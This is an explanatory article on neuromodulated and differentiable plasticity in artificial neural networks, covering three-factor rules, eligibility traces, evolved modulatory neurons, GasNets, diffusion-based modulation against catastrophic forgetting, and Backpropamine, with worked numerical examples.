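# Differentiable neuromodulated plasticity in artificial neural networks, and whether it resembles emotion

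## Hebbian learning, neuromodulators and learning settings

Neuromodulated plasticity lets an artificial neural network keep learning while it is in use. One part of the network continually computes a number that controls how much the network's connections change and in which direction. Researchers borrowed the idea from neuromodulators, brain chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline that alter how neurons respond or how the connections between them change. In the differentiable version, gradient descent, the usual training method, shapes the part that computes the number. Neuromodulators also play a role in emotion, which raises the partly psychological question of whether this number resembles emotional modulation or is an ordinary learning setting with a biological name.

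Two networks learning the same task can have their learning speed controlled in different ways. In the first, an engineer slows learning over time by cutting the learning rate after the fifth pass through the data and again after every later pass. In the second, a neuron inside the network outputs a number that controls how much connections change. They change a lot when the number is large and not at all when it is zero. If the task changes without warning, the first network keeps slowing down because its schedule is fixed in advance. The second may speed up again, if training has given it a neuron that responds to the change.

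A single experiment can contain both arrangements. In *Backpropamine*, Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) built networks that predict the next word of a text. In some of them, one neuron per layer controlled rapid changes to the connections as the network read. The procedure that trained the whole network followed a preset schedule of 13 passes through the data, with a learning rate that started at 1.0 and began to fall at the fourth, fifth or sixth pass, whichever had worked best in an earlier search. The neuron and the schedule governed different kinds of learning, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

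### Connections that change while the network works

An artificial neuron multiplies each input it receives from another neuron by a number called the connection's weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The sending neuron is called presynaptic and the receiving neuron postsynaptic. These terms come from the synapse, the junction between two cells in a brain. In most artificial networks, the weights change during training and then stay fixed.

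Hebbian plasticity keeps them moving. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, gives the simplest mathematical version:

change in weight = learning rate × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

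With a learning rate of 0.1 and both activities at 1, the weight grows by 0.1. If either neuron is silent, the weight doesn't change. Many artificial neurons can also have negative activity, and the connection weakens when the two activities have opposite signs. The rule is known to be unstable because a stronger connection makes joint activity more likely, which strengthens the connection further. To keep the weights from growing indefinitely, modellers add a gradual decay or a hard limit.

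In *Differentiable plasticity*, Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018) gave each connection an ordinary fixed weight and a plastic weight, which is a running record of the two neurons' joint activity multiplied by a coefficient. For example, suppose a connection has a fixed weight of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.4. The record is zero at the start of an episode, so the connection's strength is 0.5. If joint activity raises the record to 0.1, the strength becomes 0.54. If the coefficient is zero, the connection behaves like an ordinary one, and if the fixed weight is zero, its strength comes entirely from activity since the episode began.

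### Learning rates and timetables

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that controls how learning proceeds but is not changed by the learning rule. Engineers usually choose hyperparameters from experience or by trying many values. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), explains that a high learning rate leads to quick learning and quick forgetting, while a low rate leads to stable memory that forms slowly. A running estimate averages over roughly the last N samples when the rate is about 1/N.

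If the quantity being estimated doesn't change, the learning rate can fall as 1/t, where t is the number of samples so far. The tenth sample then moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards itself, the thousandth moves it a thousandth of the way, and the estimate is always exactly the plain average of all samples seen. This is a schedule in the strict sense, a learning setting that depends only on time.

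This schedule fails when the value being estimated changes. Suppose the true value is 0 for a thousand samples and then jumps to 1. After another thousand samples, the estimate has reached only 0.5, and each new sample moves it less. An engineer who knew when the jump was coming could schedule a burst of fast learning, but one who didn't would want the learning rate to depend on events, which is one practical reason to add a modulatory signal.

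### The third factor

Another reason concerns the direction of learning as well as its speed. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) gives the example of an animal that turns left at the junction of a T-shaped maze. Neurons that represent the junction are active together with neurons that represent the turn. Hebb's rule has no term for success, so it strengthens the link between them whether or not there is food at the end of the left arm.

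A three-factor rule supplies one. It multiplies the Hebbian change by a modulatory signal, M:

change in weight = learning rate × M × presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity

With the learning rate still at 0.1 and both activities at 1, the weight rises by 0.1 when M is +1, as it would under Hebb's rule. When M is 0, the weight does not change, however active the two neurons are. When M is −1, the weight falls by 0.1, so joint activity weakens the connection instead of strengthening it. In the maze, food could make M positive and an empty arm could make it negative. The sign of M determines only the direction of the weight change. It is different from valence, the positive or negative character of an emotional state, because a network could in principle use a negative M after good news.

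Food usually arrives some time after the turn, by which point the neurons involved may have stopped firing. Theorists deal with the delay by adding an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent joint activity at each connection. The weight changes only if M arrives before the trace has gone. If a trace of 0.1 has faded to 0.05 when an M of +1 arrives, the weight rises by 0.05. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) explains why the speed of fading matters, using the example of a baby who grasps at a bottle and succeeds on the third try. If the trace lasts much less than a second, it is gone before the milk comes, and if it lasts much longer, the milk reinforces the two failed attempts nearly as much as the successful one.

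Gerstner and colleagues trace the rule to the 1960s. Relatively few machine learning researchers have studied it, and Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, still describe neuromodulation as underexplored.

For the comparison with schedules, the most important fact about the equation is that M multiplies the learning rate. An M of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the rate, and Miconi and colleagues' simplest networks in *Backpropamine* replace the separate learning rate with M. Frémaux and Gerstner list several signals that M can carry, including reward, reward minus expected reward, surprise and a constant. A constant M gives plain Hebbian learning again, and an M that falls as 1/t is a learning-rate schedule. We therefore can't tell from the equation alone whether a network is neuromodulated or follows a schedule, and the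 difference has to lie in how M gets its values.

### Two loops of learning

A network can store the letters of one alphabet in its fixed weights, but to recognise the letters of any alphabet, including ones its designers never saw, it has to learn them as it encounters them. This involves learning at two speeds. In the inner loop, which lasts for one episode or lifetime, plastic weights change as the network encounters its alphabet. In the outer loop, which runs across many episodes, evolution or gradient descent adjusts what the network carries from one episode to the next: the fixed weights, the coefficients that set how plastic each connection is, and the weights that feed the neuron producing M.

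Evolution here means randomly varying a network and keeping the variants that perform well. Gradient descent instead calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would alter the error, then adjusts all the numbers at once to reduce it. In a plastic network, this calculation has to pass through the plastic changes themselves. This is possible because those changes consist of sums and products, which have derivatives.

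A single connection is enough to show the step. Two neurons are active together once, while the signal has the value M, and later the presynaptic neuron is active again. Leaving aside the neuron's output curve, the later output is:

(fixed weight + coefficient × learning rate × M × pre × post) × later input

Each unit of M changes that output by the coefficient times the learning rate times the three activities. With a coefficient of 0.4, a learning rate of 0.1 and all activities at 1, this is 0.04. Raising M by 0.5 at the earlier moment would therefore have raised the later output by 0.02. If the output was too low, gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce M so that M will be larger at similar moments. Because the plasticity is differentiable, errors at the end of an episode can train the network in when to learn.

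In the next-word experiment, the schedule applied to the outer loop and the neuron's signal to the inner loop, so they were not alternatives to each other. A fair comparison would test the neuron's signal against a schedule for the inner loop, such as a plastic learning rate that falls in the same way during every episode.

### Neuromodulators and emotional modulation

*Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, a review of devices that connect to nervous systems, describes neuromodulation in brains as usually slower than direct transmission between neurons and as reaching many cells at once. The cells that make dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine sit in a few small areas and send fibres widely through the brain. These chemicals do more than change synapses. Noradrenaline also alters how steeply neurons respond to their input, according to the review *Research progress on the role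 of the locus coeruleus in cognitive function*. Tsuboi, Nagai and colleagues (2024), in *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions*, attribute the influence of dopamine and acetylcholine on emotion to a shift in the balance between excitation and inhibition. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, describe several neuromodulators contributing to the same task, rather than each having its own. Emotional modulation is the change in learning, attention or action that accompanies an emotional state in an animal, as when a frightened animal learns in one trial to avoid a place. This definition does not cover what the animal feels, and it leaves open whether emotion simply is a system for adjusting learning, as some theorists hold.

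### Origin, scope and content

Discussions of modulatory signals tend to run three properties together: who computes the signal, how widely it reaches, and what it responds to.

The origin of the modulatory signal M causes the most confusion, partly because Frémaux and Gerstner call M "extrinsic", meaning that neither the synapse nor the two neurons it joins produce it. A dopamine cell is extrinsic to the synapses it acts on, but it is still part of the brain. A signal is self-generated when the network computes it from its own activity, even if that activity reflects an outside reward. M is therefore external if an experimenter feeds the reward straight into the learning rule as M, but self-generated if the reward is one of several inputs that a neuron in the network turns into M. The outer loop built that neuron's connections, much as evolution built the dopamine system, but it does not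 supply the value of M at any given moment.

A neuromodulatory signal can act on anything from a single synapse to the whole network. Tyulmankov calls a signal "global" when all the synapses in a circuit share it and "local" when each neuron or synapse can have its own. *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023), on robot control, uses a "regional" signal that falls in between. A global signal can still have precise effects. Frémaux and Gerstner imagine a network that has learned to recognize apples and is shown a banana for the first time. The novelty signal reaches both the apple and banana synapses, but only the banana neurons are active together, so only their connections grow stronger. However, a global signal cannot give different neurons different corrections at the same moment, which Tyulmankov notes is necessary for learning a detailed target pattern.

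The signal's content is what makes it rise and fall, which can be reward, surprise, novelty or elapsed time. Content varies independently of origin, meaning whether the network or a separate system produces the signal. In *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for example, a separate, evolved controller adjusts each layer's learning settings in response to neural activity, so its signal reacts to events as a self-generated one would.

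| Signal | Origin | Scope | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate on a timetable | Engineer, in advance | Usually the whole network | Elapsed time |
| Reward used directly as M | Environment | All plastic synapses | Reward |
| Controller in *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks* | Separate evolved system | One layer at a time | Neural activity and time |
| M in the next-word networks of Miconi and colleagues | A neuron in the network | One layer | Whatever training made useful |
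| Dopamine, as Gerstner and colleagues describe it | Cells in the brain | Large regions, though not every synapse | Largely reward minus expected reward |

The first and fourth rows differ in both the origin and the content of the signal. If the network with its own signal learns better, the advantage may come from responding to events, which an outside controller could also do. Origin alone makes no difference to what a network learns within an episode. If an experimenter records every value of M from one run and feeds them from outside to an identical network with the same inputs and the same random choices, every weight will change in the same way, because the rule contains the value of M but no term for its source. The two networks can learn differently only if something happens in the second run that did not happen in the first.

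## Experiments with evolved networks

### Modulatory neurons in a maze

Researchers evolved modulatory signals well before they trained them by gradient descent. Evolution requires a score for each network but no derivatives, so it can optimize features that are hard to optimize by gradient descent, such as the number of neurons and which of them produce M.

Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, gave evolution two kinds of neuron to build with. A standard neuron passes its activity to other neurons in the usual way. A modulatory neuron leaves the activity of its targets alone. Its output adds to a separate total, m, at each target, and m controls how much the target's incoming connections change:

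change in weight = tanh(m/2) × plasticity term

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the result plays the part of M in the three-factor rule. The plasticity term is broader than Hebb's rule:

plasticity term = learning rate × (A × pre × post + B × pre + C × post + D)

The learning rate and the numbers A to D evolved along with the wiring. If only A differs from zero, the result is an ordinary three-factor rule, but evolution did not always produce one. In one network that solved the harder of the two tasks, A, B and D were all zero. This network learned without Hebbian plasticity, because its weight changes depended on the modulatory signal m and the receiving neuron's activity but not on the sending neuron's.

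Earlier studies had used a simulated bee that chose between flowers whose rewards changed. As Soltoggio and colleagues recount, a 2002 study evolved bees with a single modulatory neuron, and their own group got better foragers in 2007 by letting evolution arrange the modulatory neurons freely. Their 2008 experiments used mazes instead. The agent started at the foot of a T-shaped maze, walked to the junction, turned into one arm, collected the reward at its end and returned to the start. One arm held a reward of 1.0 and the other a reward of 0.2. The agent made 100 trips in its lifetime, and the large reward switched arms after about 50 trips, give or take 15. In a double maze, which had two junctions in a row and four ends, the agent made 200 trips. The penalty was 0.4 for crashing into a wall and 0.3 for failing to return to the start.

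The network had inputs for being at a junction, at the end of an arm and at home, and one for the size of the reward it had just collected. No input indicated when the reward moved. The signal m was self-generated, since modulatory neurons could compute it from several inputs, only one of which was the reward.

A perfect agent averages 98.8 in the single maze, rather than 100. It picks the wrong arm half the time on its first trip, and it goes to the old arm once after the reward has moved. Each mistake lowers its score by 0.8.

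The researchers ran evolution 50 times under each of three conditions. In the first, they held modulation (m) at 0, so the weights never changed. In the second, they held m at 1, so every connection was always plastic. In the third, the network could vary m. They then tested the best network from each run over 100 new lifetimes. The plastic networks did far better than those with fixed weights. Modulation improved performance only a little in the single maze but a great deal in the double maze, where the modulated networks came close to the best possible average of 195.2.

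The second condition is effectively a constant schedule, the simplest kind. On the harder maze, a signal computed by the network itself worked better. Soltoggio and colleagues didn't test a schedule that varied over the lifetime, but it would have had little basis for timing its changes, because the reward moved at an unpredictable time.

Two further tests showed that the networks relied on their modulatory neurons. In one, the researchers let evolution continue for another thousand generations in which mutations could delete neurons but not add them. About two modulatory neurons per network survived when they could affect plasticity, but they died out when they had no effect on it. In the other, they switched off modulation in networks that had already evolved. The agents still walked straight along corridors and turned at junctions, but most could turn in only one direction, and none learned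 where the large reward was. They did worse than agents whose networks had evolved with plain plasticity.

Soltoggio and colleagues concluded from this that modulation had opened up a different sort of solution that evolution could reach more easily. They did not think it had given the networks an ability that plain plasticity could never provide. They left for later how the activity of the modulatory neurons related to reward, so we know that these networks depended on a self-generated signal but not what made it rise and fall.

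### Forgetting between seasons

An agent in a maze has to drop an old habit when the reward moves. Other tasks require it to keep the old habit while learning a new one, and artificial networks are notoriously bad at this. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, define catastrophic forgetting as the complete loss of earlier learning when a network is exposed to new information. They attribute it to how networks spread each piece of information over many connections. New learning changes some of the connections that the old knowledge depends on. A modulatory signal might prevent this by freezing some connections while others change.

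In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) tested the idea on a simulated animal that had to learn what to eat. Each year had a five-day summer and a five-day winter. In summer the animal met four foods once a day, two nutritious and two poisonous, and in winter it met four different foods. The summer foods returned the next year with the same properties. A lifetime lasted three years. Which foods were poisonous changed at random between lifetimes, so animals could not inherit the right choices. An animal that ate everything or nothing scored 0.5, and a perfect one scored 1.

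The networks had the same kind of modulatory neurons as in the maze experiments, as well as inputs for reward and punishment. Ellefsen and colleagues suspected that modulatory neurons would not be enough unless the network was also modular, with clusters of closely connected neurons and few links between clusters. When two skills use the same neurons, it is hard to keep one skill fixed while the other changes. They produced modular networks by making selection in half of the runs favour fewer connections as well as success at the eating task.

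The researchers ran evolution 100 times in each condition, for 20,000 generations per run. They also ran it without modulatory neurons, holding M at 1 throughout, and in a version that wiped the animal's memory at every change of season by resetting the modulated weights to random values. The median scores were as follows.

| Condition | No charge for connections | Charge for connections |
|---|---|---|
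| M constant (plain Hebbian learning) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Evolved modulatory neurons | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Evolved modulatory neurons, memory wiped every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Modulatory neurons raised the score by 0.08 in networks with no penalty for connections and by 0.22 in networks with one. These results fit Ellefsen and colleagues' description of neuromodulation as necessary but not sufficient for learning without forgetting. A signal that can switch learning on and off is of limited use if switching it off anywhere in the network also stops learning that the animal needs.

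As the bottom row shows, wiping the memory of the networks that were penalized for connections lowered their score from 0.94 to 0.91, so what they remembered from earlier seasons had helped them somewhat. Surprisingly, wiping the memory of the other networks raised their score from 0.78 to 0.91, so what they retained from the last season had been interfering with their performance. The two groups performed equally well once their memories were wiped, which is good evidence that the first group's advantage came from better retention.

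It is less certain that modularity reduced the forgetting. The penalty on connections produced networks with a median of 35.5 connections instead of 82, and sparse networks might forget less for reasons unrelated to modules. Ellefsen and colleagues say that they can't rule this out. The modules were also not quite the ones they had hoped for. In 31% of the runs with the penalty, compared with 4% of those without it, the reward and punishment inputs were in a different module from the food inputs, which separates learning from acting but not summer from winter.

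### GasNets

Meanwhile, robotics researchers had been simulating chemicals that spread through a network. *Better Living Through Chemistry* (Husbands, Smith and colleagues, 1998) introduced the GasNet, a network whose nodes have positions on a flat surface and can release one of two simulated gases. The gases were modelled on nitric oxide, which passes straight through cell membranes in the brain and so can affect neurons that have no connection to the cell that made it. A node starts to emit gas when its activity or the surrounding gas concentration passes a threshold. The gas thins out with distance from the node and takes time to build up and clear.

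The connection weights in a GasNet are fixed at +1 or −1, and the gas instead alters how steeply a node's output responds to its input. One gas raises the number that sets the steepness and the other lowers it. This is closer to what noradrenaline does to the responsiveness of neurons than to what dopamine does to synapses. The network generates the signal itself, but the signal leaves no record in the connections, and once the gas has cleared, the node responds as it did before.

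The gas still made evolution much faster. In one task, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and ignore another white shape under very uneven lighting. Husbands, in *Evolving Robot Behaviours with Diffusing Gas Networks*, reports that GasNets needed roughly a tenth as many evaluations as more conventional networks to produce successful behaviour. Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, found that GasNets also evolved faster than the same networks without gas. They attributed this to timing, because evolution could set how quickly each node's gas built up and cleared, from 1 to 11 time steps, and so match the network to the pace of events in the robot's surroundings. GasNets also adapted faster when the researchers changed the surroundings and let evolution continue from networks that already worked.

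### Diffusion that controls learning

Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, combined a spreading chemical with modulated plasticity. The chemical controls weight changes, as the modulatory neurons of Soltoggio and colleagues do, but it reaches every node within a certain distance without a connection to each one. The experiment examined whether forgetting disappears when each season has its own module, a question left open by the 2015 study, which Clune had also worked on.

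They kept the seasons but changed the food. Each food item is now a string of three values, each 1 or −1, and the animal meets all eight possible items every day. In each season, one of the three positions determines whether an item is nutritious. The nutritious items might be those with −1 in the first position in summer and those with 1 in the second position in winter, so the same item can be food in summer and poison in winter. The network receives the items through the same three inputs in both seasons, whereas the 2015 networks had separate inputs for summer and winter foods.

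The networks have five layers, with 5, 12, 8, 6 and 2 nodes. Besides the three food inputs there are two for feedback, one for each season. The relevant one receives 1 after the animal has eaten something nutritious, −1 after it has eaten poison and 0 if it has left the item alone. During the other season it stays at 0. There are also two outputs. In summer only the left one decides whether the animal eats, and in winter only the right one does. Velez and Clune score a lifetime by this formula:

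fitness = 0.5 + (nutritious items eaten − poisonous items eaten) / all items

Half of the items are nutritious, so an animal that eats all of those and no others scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The experiment compared four treatments, with 50 independent runs each. Two used ordinary modulatory neurons, connected to their targets by evolved wiring, and two used the diffusing chemical. Within each pair, one treatment selected for performance alone and the other also penalized connections. Each run lasted 20,000 generations with a population of 400. Selection used the average score over four lifetimes with different food rules, and the rules changed every generation.

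The rule for weight changes is the same in all four treatments:

change in weight = 0.002 × m × pre × post

What differs is how each node gets its m. In the wired networks it comes from modulatory neurons with connections to that node. In the diffusing networks it comes from two fixed points in the space that the network occupies, one at coordinates (−3, 2) and one at (3, 2). The left point has the value of the summer feedback and the right point the value of the winter feedback. A node at distance d₁ from the summer source and d₂ from the winter source receives:

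m = φ(summer feedback × g(d₁) + winter feedback × g(d₂))

Here g describes how the chemical thins out. It is a bell curve with a width, σ, of 0.5, and Velez and Clune cut it off at a distance of 1.5:

g(d) = e^(−2) / √(2πσ²) × e^(−d²/(2σ²)) for d up to 1.5, and 0 beyond

The function φ is a steep S-shaped curve that keeps m between −1 and 1:

φ(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(−32x)) − 1

If the animal has just eaten something nutritious in summer, the summer source is at 1 and the winter source is at 0. With σ at 0.5, the first part of g is about 0.108. For a node at a distance of 0.5 from the source, the second part is e^(−0.5), or 0.607, so g is about 0.066, and φ turns this into an m of 0.78. For a node at a distance of 1.0, the second part drops to e^(−2), or 0.135, so g is about 0.015 and m is 0.23. The table gives the weight change for a connection into each node when both connected nodes have an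 activity of 1.

| Distance from the active source | m | Weight change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.0019 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.0016 |
| 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0005 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| More than 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the item had been poisonous, the source would have been at −1 and the same weights would have fallen by the same amounts. To save computing time, Velez and Clune assumed that the chemical fills its circle instantly. Unlike the gas in a GasNet, it never lingers after the event that released it.

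These small changes can add up to a large effect on a node's output, because nodes compute their output with the same steep curve φ. Weights start out between −1 and 1, and forty changes of 0.0016 in the same direction, one for each item in a season, would add about 0.06 to a weight. If the node's other inputs cancel out, that is enough to move its output from 0 to about 0.76.

The equations also make it fairly clear why the method should prevent forgetting. The two sources are 6 units apart and each reaches 1.5 units, so no node is within range of both. In winter the summer source is at 0, which makes m zero at every node near it. Connections into those nodes can't change until summer returns, so anything the network has stored there is preserved. Evolution still has to find starting weights that route each season's decision through that season's region.

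### Results

Velez and Clune took the best network from the last generation of each run and tested it over 80 new lifetimes. At the end of every season they paused learning and checked whether the network would make the right choice for every item in both seasons, which they called a Perfect association. A network can't normally achieve this at the end of the first summer, because it hasn't been through a winter. Each network therefore has five chances per lifetime, or 400 in all.

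The diffusing networks had a median of 395 Perfect associations without a penalty for connections and 381 with one. Both kinds of wired network had a median of 84.

That score of 84 is what a network gets with no lasting memory of the other season. The food rule for a season consists of one of three positions and one of two values, so there are six possible rules. By chance, summer and winter will have the same rule in about one lifetime in six, or about 13 in 80. In this set of 80 it happened 14 times. A network that learns the summer rule in such a lifetime has learned the winter rule as well, and it will pass the check at the end of all six seasons, including the first. Fourteen lifetimes times six seasons gives 84. The other 66 lifetimes added nothing to the median. (By the same arithmetic, a network with a flawless memory could reach 414, because the figure of 400 leaves these coincidences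 out.)

Two other measures support this result. The diffusing networks retained a median of 91.8% of seasonal associations from one season to the next, and the wired networks retained 29.6%. Velez and Clune warn that this measure can give a high score to a network that learned little in the first place, so they also switched off learning at the end of each lifetime and tested both seasons again. The diffusing networks had a median fitness of 1. The wired networks had 0.75, the average of a perfect season and one at the baseline of 0.5, because they had kept the winter rule, which they learned last, and lost the summer one. The wired networks could learn, but during their lives they had to relearn the rules every season, and their scores fell each time the season changed.

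To find out where each network stored its rules, Velez and Clune removed connections in different combinations and kept the smallest set that preserved the network's behaviour. In the best networks, this usually left two separate paths, one from the deciding summer input to the summer output and another for winter. They checked this by cutting single connections, and cutting one on the summer path lowered only the summer score. In the diffusing networks, connections that ended up in the summer path changed in summer, and those that ended up in the winter path changed in winter. In the wired networks, learning in one season also altered connections that the other season needed. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the performance results, because Velez and Clune plotted only connections that ended up in one of the paths and ran no statistical tests on the differences.

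A few of the wired networks also evolved separate paths, and they forgot little or nothing. The old rule is protected if the connections that store it don't change while the network learns the new one, and this can happen without the chemical. Wired networks rarely evolve this protection because it needs many separate mutations, each adding a connection from a modulatory neuron to one of the right targets, while a diffusing source covers a whole neighbourhood at once.

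### What the experimenters supplied

Velez and Clune gave the diffusing networks a good deal of help. They chose the number of sources, placed them by hand and connected each one directly to the feedback from one season. The wired networks received the same feedback as inputs, but evolution had to find a route from those inputs to modulatory neurons and on to the right parts of the network. Velez and Clune acknowledge that they designed the task and the method to make a modular solution as easy as possible to reach, because they wanted to know whether diffusion would work where they most expected it to.

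The diffusing signal was therefore not self-generated. The animal's choices affected it, since feedback came only when the animal ate, but no node computed its value. It wasn't network-wide either, because each source reached only 1.5 units. The wired networks, which did compute m from their own activity, forgot nearly everything, while the diffusing networks remembered. This shows that a network can benefit greatly from a modulatory signal it doesn't compute. It provides little evidence about whether networks in general do better with an internal or an external signal, because only the external one already separated summer from winter.

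The penalty on connections, which had a large effect in 2015, made no difference to the wired networks' performance in the new study. Velez and Clune think the new task was easy enough that the networks didn't need it. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.002 and gave each season its own output, so the scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

In preliminary experiments, Velez and Clune had already tried letting evolution place the diffusing nodes, but it worked badly. In some runs, evolution added stray connections to the nodes, so they released their chemical in the wrong season. In others, it put the nodes too close together, and learning spread through both regions at once. Researchers had evolved the positions of diffusing nodes in GasNets for two decades, but a misplaced node in a GasNet only changes how its neighbours respond for a while, whereas a misplaced node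 here overwrites what they have learned. Velez and Clune suggested evolving a second network to set the pattern of chemical concentration across the first, which would remove the need for diffusing nodes.

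## Experiments with networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent makes it practical to train networks with millions of connections, whereas the modulated networks that evolution produced had hundreds. Thomas Miconi and colleagues at Uber AI Labs, including Jeff Clune, who also worked on the seasonal-food experiments, applied gradient descent to modulated plasticity in two steps. In *Differentiable plasticity* they trained networks with plain Hebbian connections, and in *Backpropamine*, first published in 2019, they added the modulatory signal.

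### Differentiable plasticity

Miconi and colleagues compute a neuron's output from the fixed weight, the record of joint activity and the coefficient of each incoming connection:

output = tanh(sum over all inputs of (fixed weight + coefficient × record) × input)

In the simplest version, the record changes after every time step by this rule:

new record = (1 − η) × old record + η × pre × post

The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the learning rate of the plastic changes. With η at 0.1, a record of 0.5 falls to 0.45 after one step without joint activity and to about 0.41 after another. The fading stops the record from growing without limit, but it also wipes out memories while the network is idle. A second version avoids this with a rule named after the Finnish researcher Erkki Oja:

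new record = old record + η × post × (pre − post × old record)

The record does not change while the receiving neuron is silent. If both neurons have an activity of 1, the record climbs towards 1 and stops there.

Gradient descent usually adjusts η along with the fixed weights and the plasticity coefficients. Because every connection has its own coefficient, training can make one connection highly plastic and leave another fixed. Earlier methods, such as the "fast weights" networks of 2016, gave all connections the same plasticity. The change takes fewer than four extra lines of code.

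A network may not need plastic connections to learn within an episode. In a recurrent network, neurons feed their activity back to one another, so the network can remember an event by keeping activity in circulation. In principle, this lets it learn anything a plastic network can, but the same neurons then have to store memories while processing new input.

Miconi and colleagues compared networks with and without plasticity on a memory test. They showed a network five random patterns of 1,000 values, each 1 or −1, three times each. Then they showed one of the patterns again with half of its values blanked out, and the network had to fill in the missing values. A plastic network with 1,001 neurons and about two million trainable parameters got fewer than 1% of the values wrong after about 200 training episodes. They could not get networks without plasticity to do this, so they shrank the task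 to two patterns of 50 values. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with built-in gates that control what it keeps, then reached an imperfect solution after about 500,000 episodes, using 2,050 neurons. A plastic network with 51 neurons needed about 2,000 episodes. The task somewhat favors plasticity, because researchers had known since the 1980s that Hebbian networks are good at completing patterns.

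When the patterns were small grey photographs with the top or bottom half missing, networks with a separate coefficient for each connection did better than networks in which all connections shared one. Some of the trained coefficients were negative, so those connections pushed the receiving neuron away from what past joint activity would predict. Miconi and colleagues suspect that these connections helped clear out activity left over from earlier pictures.

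On a standard test with handwritten characters, the plastic network was competitive but not the best. It received one labelled example of each of five unfamiliar characters, then had to classify a new example of one of them. It was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% and 99.07% for two other methods, but it had only 320 plastic connections, all in its last layer.

In all these networks, η was a single number that stayed constant through the episode, so the network recorded everything at the same rate. That works for a memory test, where any pattern may come back, but less well for an animal in a maze, where most of what happens isn't worth remembering. The 2018 study ended by proposing neuromodulation as a next step, for instance by making η depend on the activity of some of the network's own neurons.

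### The equations of backpropamine

Miconi and colleagues first simplified the rule for the record. In place of fading or Oja's correction, they cut the record off at −1 and 1:

new record = clip(old record + η × pre × post)

The function "clip" leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces any number outside that range with the nearer limit. Clipping worked at least as well as the older methods on the tasks tested. It also separates the roles of η, which sets how fast the record changes, and the coefficient, which limits the record's effect. With a coefficient of 0.4, the plastic weight stays between −0.4 and 0.4.

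What they call simple neuromodulation replaces η with the modulatory signal:

new record = clip(old record + M × pre × post)

M is the output of a neuron in the same network. In the first two experiments, that neuron receives input from the recurrent neurons, as the neurons that choose actions do, and a tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1.

Retroactive neuromodulation adds an eligibility trace to each connection and needs two rules:

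new record = clip(old record + M × old trace)

new trace = (1 − η) × old trace + η × pre × post

The second rule applies the fading rule from 2018 to the trace. The trace does not directly affect the neuron's output. The design imitates dopamine, which in some experiments affected synapses that had been active about a second earlier.

In the retroactive form, training sets η, the fixed weights and the coefficients between episodes, and they stay constant during each episode. Only the neurons' activity, the value of M, the traces and the records change within an episode.

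In the experiments with rewards, the outer loop used advantage actor-critic. The network has an extra output that predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The network also receives the previous step's reward as an input. During an episode, the reward itself can affect M only through this input and the trained weights.

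### A signal that arrives late

The two forms differ most when information about whether an event mattered reaches the network only later. Suppose that η is 0.5 in the retroactive form, and that two connected neurons are active together only at step 1, with a joint activity of 1. M is 0.8 at step 3 and 0 at every other step. The trace and the record both start at 0.

| Step | Joint activity | M | Trace during the step | Retroactive record after the step | Simple record after the step |
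|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0 |

The joint activity at step 1 adds 0.5 to the trace. Half of that is left at step 3, when M is 0.8, so 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 is added to the record. If the coefficient is 1, the plastic weight is now 0.2, and it stays there after the trace has faded. Under simple modulation, the same events don't change the weight, because the update is the product of M and the joint activity, and M is 0 at step 1 while the joint activity is 0 at step 3.

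If M is −0.8 at step 3, the record becomes −0.2. A connection with a positive coefficient then weakens by as much as it would have strengthened had M been 0.8, while one with a negative coefficient grows stronger. To tell which connections are weakening at a given moment, we need to know their coefficients as well as the sign of M.

The retroactive form also has a small limitation, because M must come at least one step after the activity it is meant to act on. If M is 0.8 at step 1 and 0 afterwards, simple modulation records 0.8 immediately, but the retroactive form records nothing because the trace is still empty at step 1 and M is 0 from step 2.

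The best η for bridging a delay with the retroactive form depends on the length of the delay. An event leaves a trace of η × (1 − η)^(k − 1) after k steps, which is largest when η is 1/k. The example's η of 0.5 is therefore the best for a delay of two steps. After ten steps, an η of 0.1 leaves a trace of about 0.039, whereas an η of 0.5 leaves about 0.001. Since η is trainable, gradient descent can fit it to the delays in the task.

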